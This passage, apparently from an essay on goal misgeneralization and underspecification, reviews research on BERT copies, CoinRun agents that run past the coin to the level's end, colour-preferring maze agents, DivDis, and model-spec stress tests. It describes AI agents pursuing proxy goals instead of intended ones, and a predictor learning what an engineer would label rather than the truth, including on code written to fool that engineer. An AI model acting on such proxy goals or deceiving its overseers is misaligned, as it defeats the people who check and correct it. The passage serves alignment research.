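The two groups also differed internally, in a way that was visible on ordinary strings. A transformer contains attention heads, each of which spreads a fixed amount of weight over the symbols read so far. In some networks, a head distinguished places where too many brackets had closed from other places. Networks with such a head usually rejected the badly nested strings. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. Those networks could learn to front either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary, and the two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark."

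So the networks already differed before they gave different answers, and someone who knew what to look for could have predicted those answers. But Li and colleagues could check what to look for only because they had many networks whose answers to the new strings they already knew. The designer of a single heating machine, with no copper to try it on, has no such collection. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting this kind of failure as a significant challenge for current methods of looking inside networks.

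### A hundred copies of one language model

The best-known early experiment of this kind used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same weights except in a small final layer, and they saw the same examples in different orders. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

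McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies used a shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A network that uses this shortcut will answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor", which it doesn't. On pairs like this, the copies averaged 19% correct, ranging from 0% to 66%.

The copies were somewhat less similar on the standard test than their scores suggest. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the 9,815 examples and disagreed on nearly 700. They also didn't split clearly between two rules on the harder sentences, since even the best copy got a third of the swapped pairs wrong. The bracket networks are a clearer example of two rules that fit the same training, but BERT is better evidence that the problem also occurs with ordinary text that nobody designed to be ambiguous.

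McCoy and colleagues think the copies differ because many settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which setting a copy reaches. A later finding fits this explanation. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that handled the shortcut sentences correctly and those that failed lie in separate "basins", regions of the space of possible weights where the error is low.

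### The coin at the end of the level

In the BERT experiment, how each copy treated the swapped sentences depended on chance. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where training seems to have produced much the same behavior every time. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and collects a coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, rewarding it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

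The goals "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward throughout training. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn whichever goal is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. They saw the same behaviour with several random seeds (the numbers a program uses to generate its random choices).

Other groups have repeated the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a normally trained *CoinRun* agent with a crude program that always moved or jumped right. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and the program in 55.5%, so the agent's small advantage may have come only from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

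Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned to follow colour and ignore shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found a different explanation. Yellow on a screen is a mix of red and green, which the agent receives as separate channels, so it can find a yellow line in either one. When the choice was between a yellow gem and a green line, some agents preferred the gem and others the line, although only the random seed differed between them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to which channel each agent had come to rely on. This explanation is incomplete, since an agent's choice between a green line and a red line accounted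 for only 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem over the red line.

Some agents were very unusual. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line but still navigated well. A designer who tested ten agents at random would have had about a 2% chance of including it.

An agent's earlier training can also affect its preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them first for one object and then for another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second, even when the two objects had nothing in common. When the objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences. So two agents that reach the same final goal equally well may choose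 differently between two other objects because of their earlier training. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts these choices with good accuracy from the training history alone. A designer can therefore use that history as evidence, in addition to test scores and the inside of the network.

### Was "go right" its goal all along?

The CoinRun agent's weights stayed the same when the coin moved, so whatever made it run past the coin was already in the agent. This case is easier to settle than Peirce's burned diamond, because anyone can copy the agent and run the test. It is also clearer than the robot that refits its map when it finds a new button, because the test doesn't change the agent.

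Calling what was already there a *goal* is harder to justify. Langosco and colleagues define an agent's behavioural objective as what it appears to be pursuing, and they ask whether the pursuit of some reward explains its movements better than a fixed table of responses does. By that standard, "go right" describes the agent well, but at first "go to the wall at the end" did too. To tell the two apart, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right.

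The training method uses two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no detectable difference to them. Someone who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so looking inside the agent for a single goal could easily have given the wrong answer.

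A third, smaller group of the bracket networks accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have accepted half of the bad ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. The networks' weights determined in advance how they would treat an unfamiliar string, but if Li and colleagues are right, no single rule covered both familiar and unfamiliar strings. It would then be misleading to say that these networks had been following the first-bracket rule all along.

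A feature inside a network can reliably indicate which rule the network follows without helping to carry out that rule. When Li and colleagues made all the attention heads spread their weight evenly, some networks got worse at rejecting badly nested strings. But networks with the more common kind of bracket-tracking head got better at it, so these heads had been interfering with the rule that their presence predicted. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to predict behaviour, and they call their position instrumentalist. A good prediction may be enough for a designer deciding whether to install a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine contains anything that deserves to be called a goal.

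The case for talking about goals is stronger for Brown and Young's agents. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score, so that a bigger gap between two scores meant a stronger preference. For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require the agents to be this consistent about objects they had never seen together. When one set of scores predicts so many new choices, it seems reasonable to say that the agent had those preferences before anyone tested it.

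Networks can also differ internally without differing in goals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) points out that a network may contain several separate mechanisms for a task that needs only one. Two networks could therefore give the same answer to every possible input and still be organised differently. This difference would not affect anything either network does unless training continues. It might matter then, because *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) claims that tidier networks are better at keeping old skills when they learn new ones.

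### What the designer can do beforehand

As with the heating machines, the difference matters to the designer before it affects anything the agent does. The designer must decide whether to release the CoinRun agent or train another, and the ordinary test score doesn't help, because an agent trying to reach the coin would score as well as one trying to reach the right-hand end.

Acting early can also take little effort. Langosco and colleagues largely fixed the problem by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, but they already knew that the coin's position was what mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that relies less on such knowledge. It searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and trains the agent on those. An agent that ignores coins falls far short when the coin is in the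 middle of the level, so the search should find such levels if it can generate them. This worked better than training on randomly varied levels, but it didn't always produce the intended policy.

### Keeping two rules and asking which is right

Another approach is to learn several rules that fit the training examples and keep them all until there is a reason to choose one. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, illustrate this with photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could learn to recognise the animals or just the backgrounds, and a photograph of a cow in the desert would show which it had learned.

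DivDis trains one network with two or more output heads (separate final layers, unrelated to attention heads). Each head must label the training photographs correctly. The method also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled photographs from the place where the network will be used, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Rewarding disagreement instead could produce two heads that both recognise backgrounds but always give opposite answers on the new photographs. A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

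Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which, during training, every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background on which the network was least accurate. DivDis scored 82.4% on this measure, while a pair of networks trained separately scored 34.8%. Using the same kind of labels to choose the better of two separately trained networks raised the score only to 36.0%. Training networks separately is therefore an unreliable way to find rival rules, because the networks may all learn the easiest one. On a less artificial task, detecting tumours in images from a hospital that had supplied no training data, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods.

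In one experiment, Lee and colleagues could tell the heads apart without any new labels. Each picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and during training the digit always matched the vehicle. Both heads gave the same answer to a training picture, but a standard technique that highlights the parts of a picture affecting the output marked the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other. A person who wants a vehicle detector can use those highlights to choose between the heads.

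Armstrong and colleagues tried a similar idea on CoinRun. Their agent first learned from levels with the coin at the right, then explored without reward 50 levels with the coin elsewhere. Their algorithm compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at a typical high-scoring image for each and picked the coin function. After further training on that function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1% for the standard agent.

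They also tried a version without the person, in which the agent maximised the average of the two functions, much as the corridor robot could average its two maps. This agent got the coin 65.4% of the time. Averaging works fairly well here because an agent can often collect the coin and still continue to the end, but it would be less useful if the two goals required opposite moves.

The paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, seems too strong, because the best agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. The algorithm is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds the two candidates.

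### Disagreements that nobody finds

Both methods need examples of the new situation before the choice matters. If the unlabelled photographs contain no cows in the desert, nothing in them leads DivDis to separate animals from backgrounds. Lee and colleagues' definitions treat two rules as the same if they agree on every photograph in that collection. This is the decision-relevance criterion applied to a sample of photographs instead of the agent's options, and the two rules may still disagree on a later photograph, such as one of a cow in the desert. Armstrong's agent could safely explore 50 new levels because they were only a game, but a pleasure maximiser can't learn about fast ships by launching 50 of them if it can't call them back.

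The person who labels the examples must also be able to recognise the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers an agent that checks computer code and learns from an engineer's labels. Even if all those labels are correct, the agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label the engineer would give. These two rules give different answers on code written to fool the engineer. A program could find examples on which the rules disagree, but the engineer's labels for them would select the rule that predicts what the engineer would say.

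Researchers can also invent cases rather than wait for them to arise. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. The researchers gave the requests to twelve leading language models of the time and found strong disagreement on more than 70,000.

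OpenAI trained five of the models to follow the same published document, so they are rather like rival translations of an old goal. On a random sample of requests, all five complied with the document 76.1% of the time. On requests where the five disagreed strongly, this fell to 17.9%. Sometimes very different answers all complied, so the document didn't determine which was best. The three models that judged compliance agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the same wording differently. A company can use such disagreements to find unclear passages and rewrite them before anything serious depends on them.

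But comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all share. All 100 copies of BERT got the same 526 standard test examples wrong. Nearly all of them also classified "The senators were helped by the managers" as implying "The senators helped the managers", and the best copy got only 4% of such passive sentences right.

### The same pixels throughout

These experiments change the agent's situation but not its ontology. The CoinRun agent receives the same kind of picture wherever the coin is, and its weights produce some response to any picture. Nothing it was trained to reach has disappeared from its model of the world, whereas atoms may disappear from the heating machine's model when it learns quantum physics. The experiments are therefore good evidence about machines that already run on U1 and U2, but much weaker evidence about which translation a machine would adopt.

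The search for disagreements is similarly limited, because someone has to supply the new cases in a form the networks can take as input, and nobody can do that for an ontology that hasn't been discovered yet. Zhang and colleagues built their requests from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Pairing values from such a list can produce a huge number of dilemmas, but they all concern things we already have words for.

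Armstrong is also interested in the harder problem of what happens when the world changes so much that old concepts stop being valid. He calls this "model splintering", and he calls extending the concepts safely to the new conditions "concept extrapolation". CoinRun is a mild test of this, because the concept of a coin still applies after someone moves the coin.
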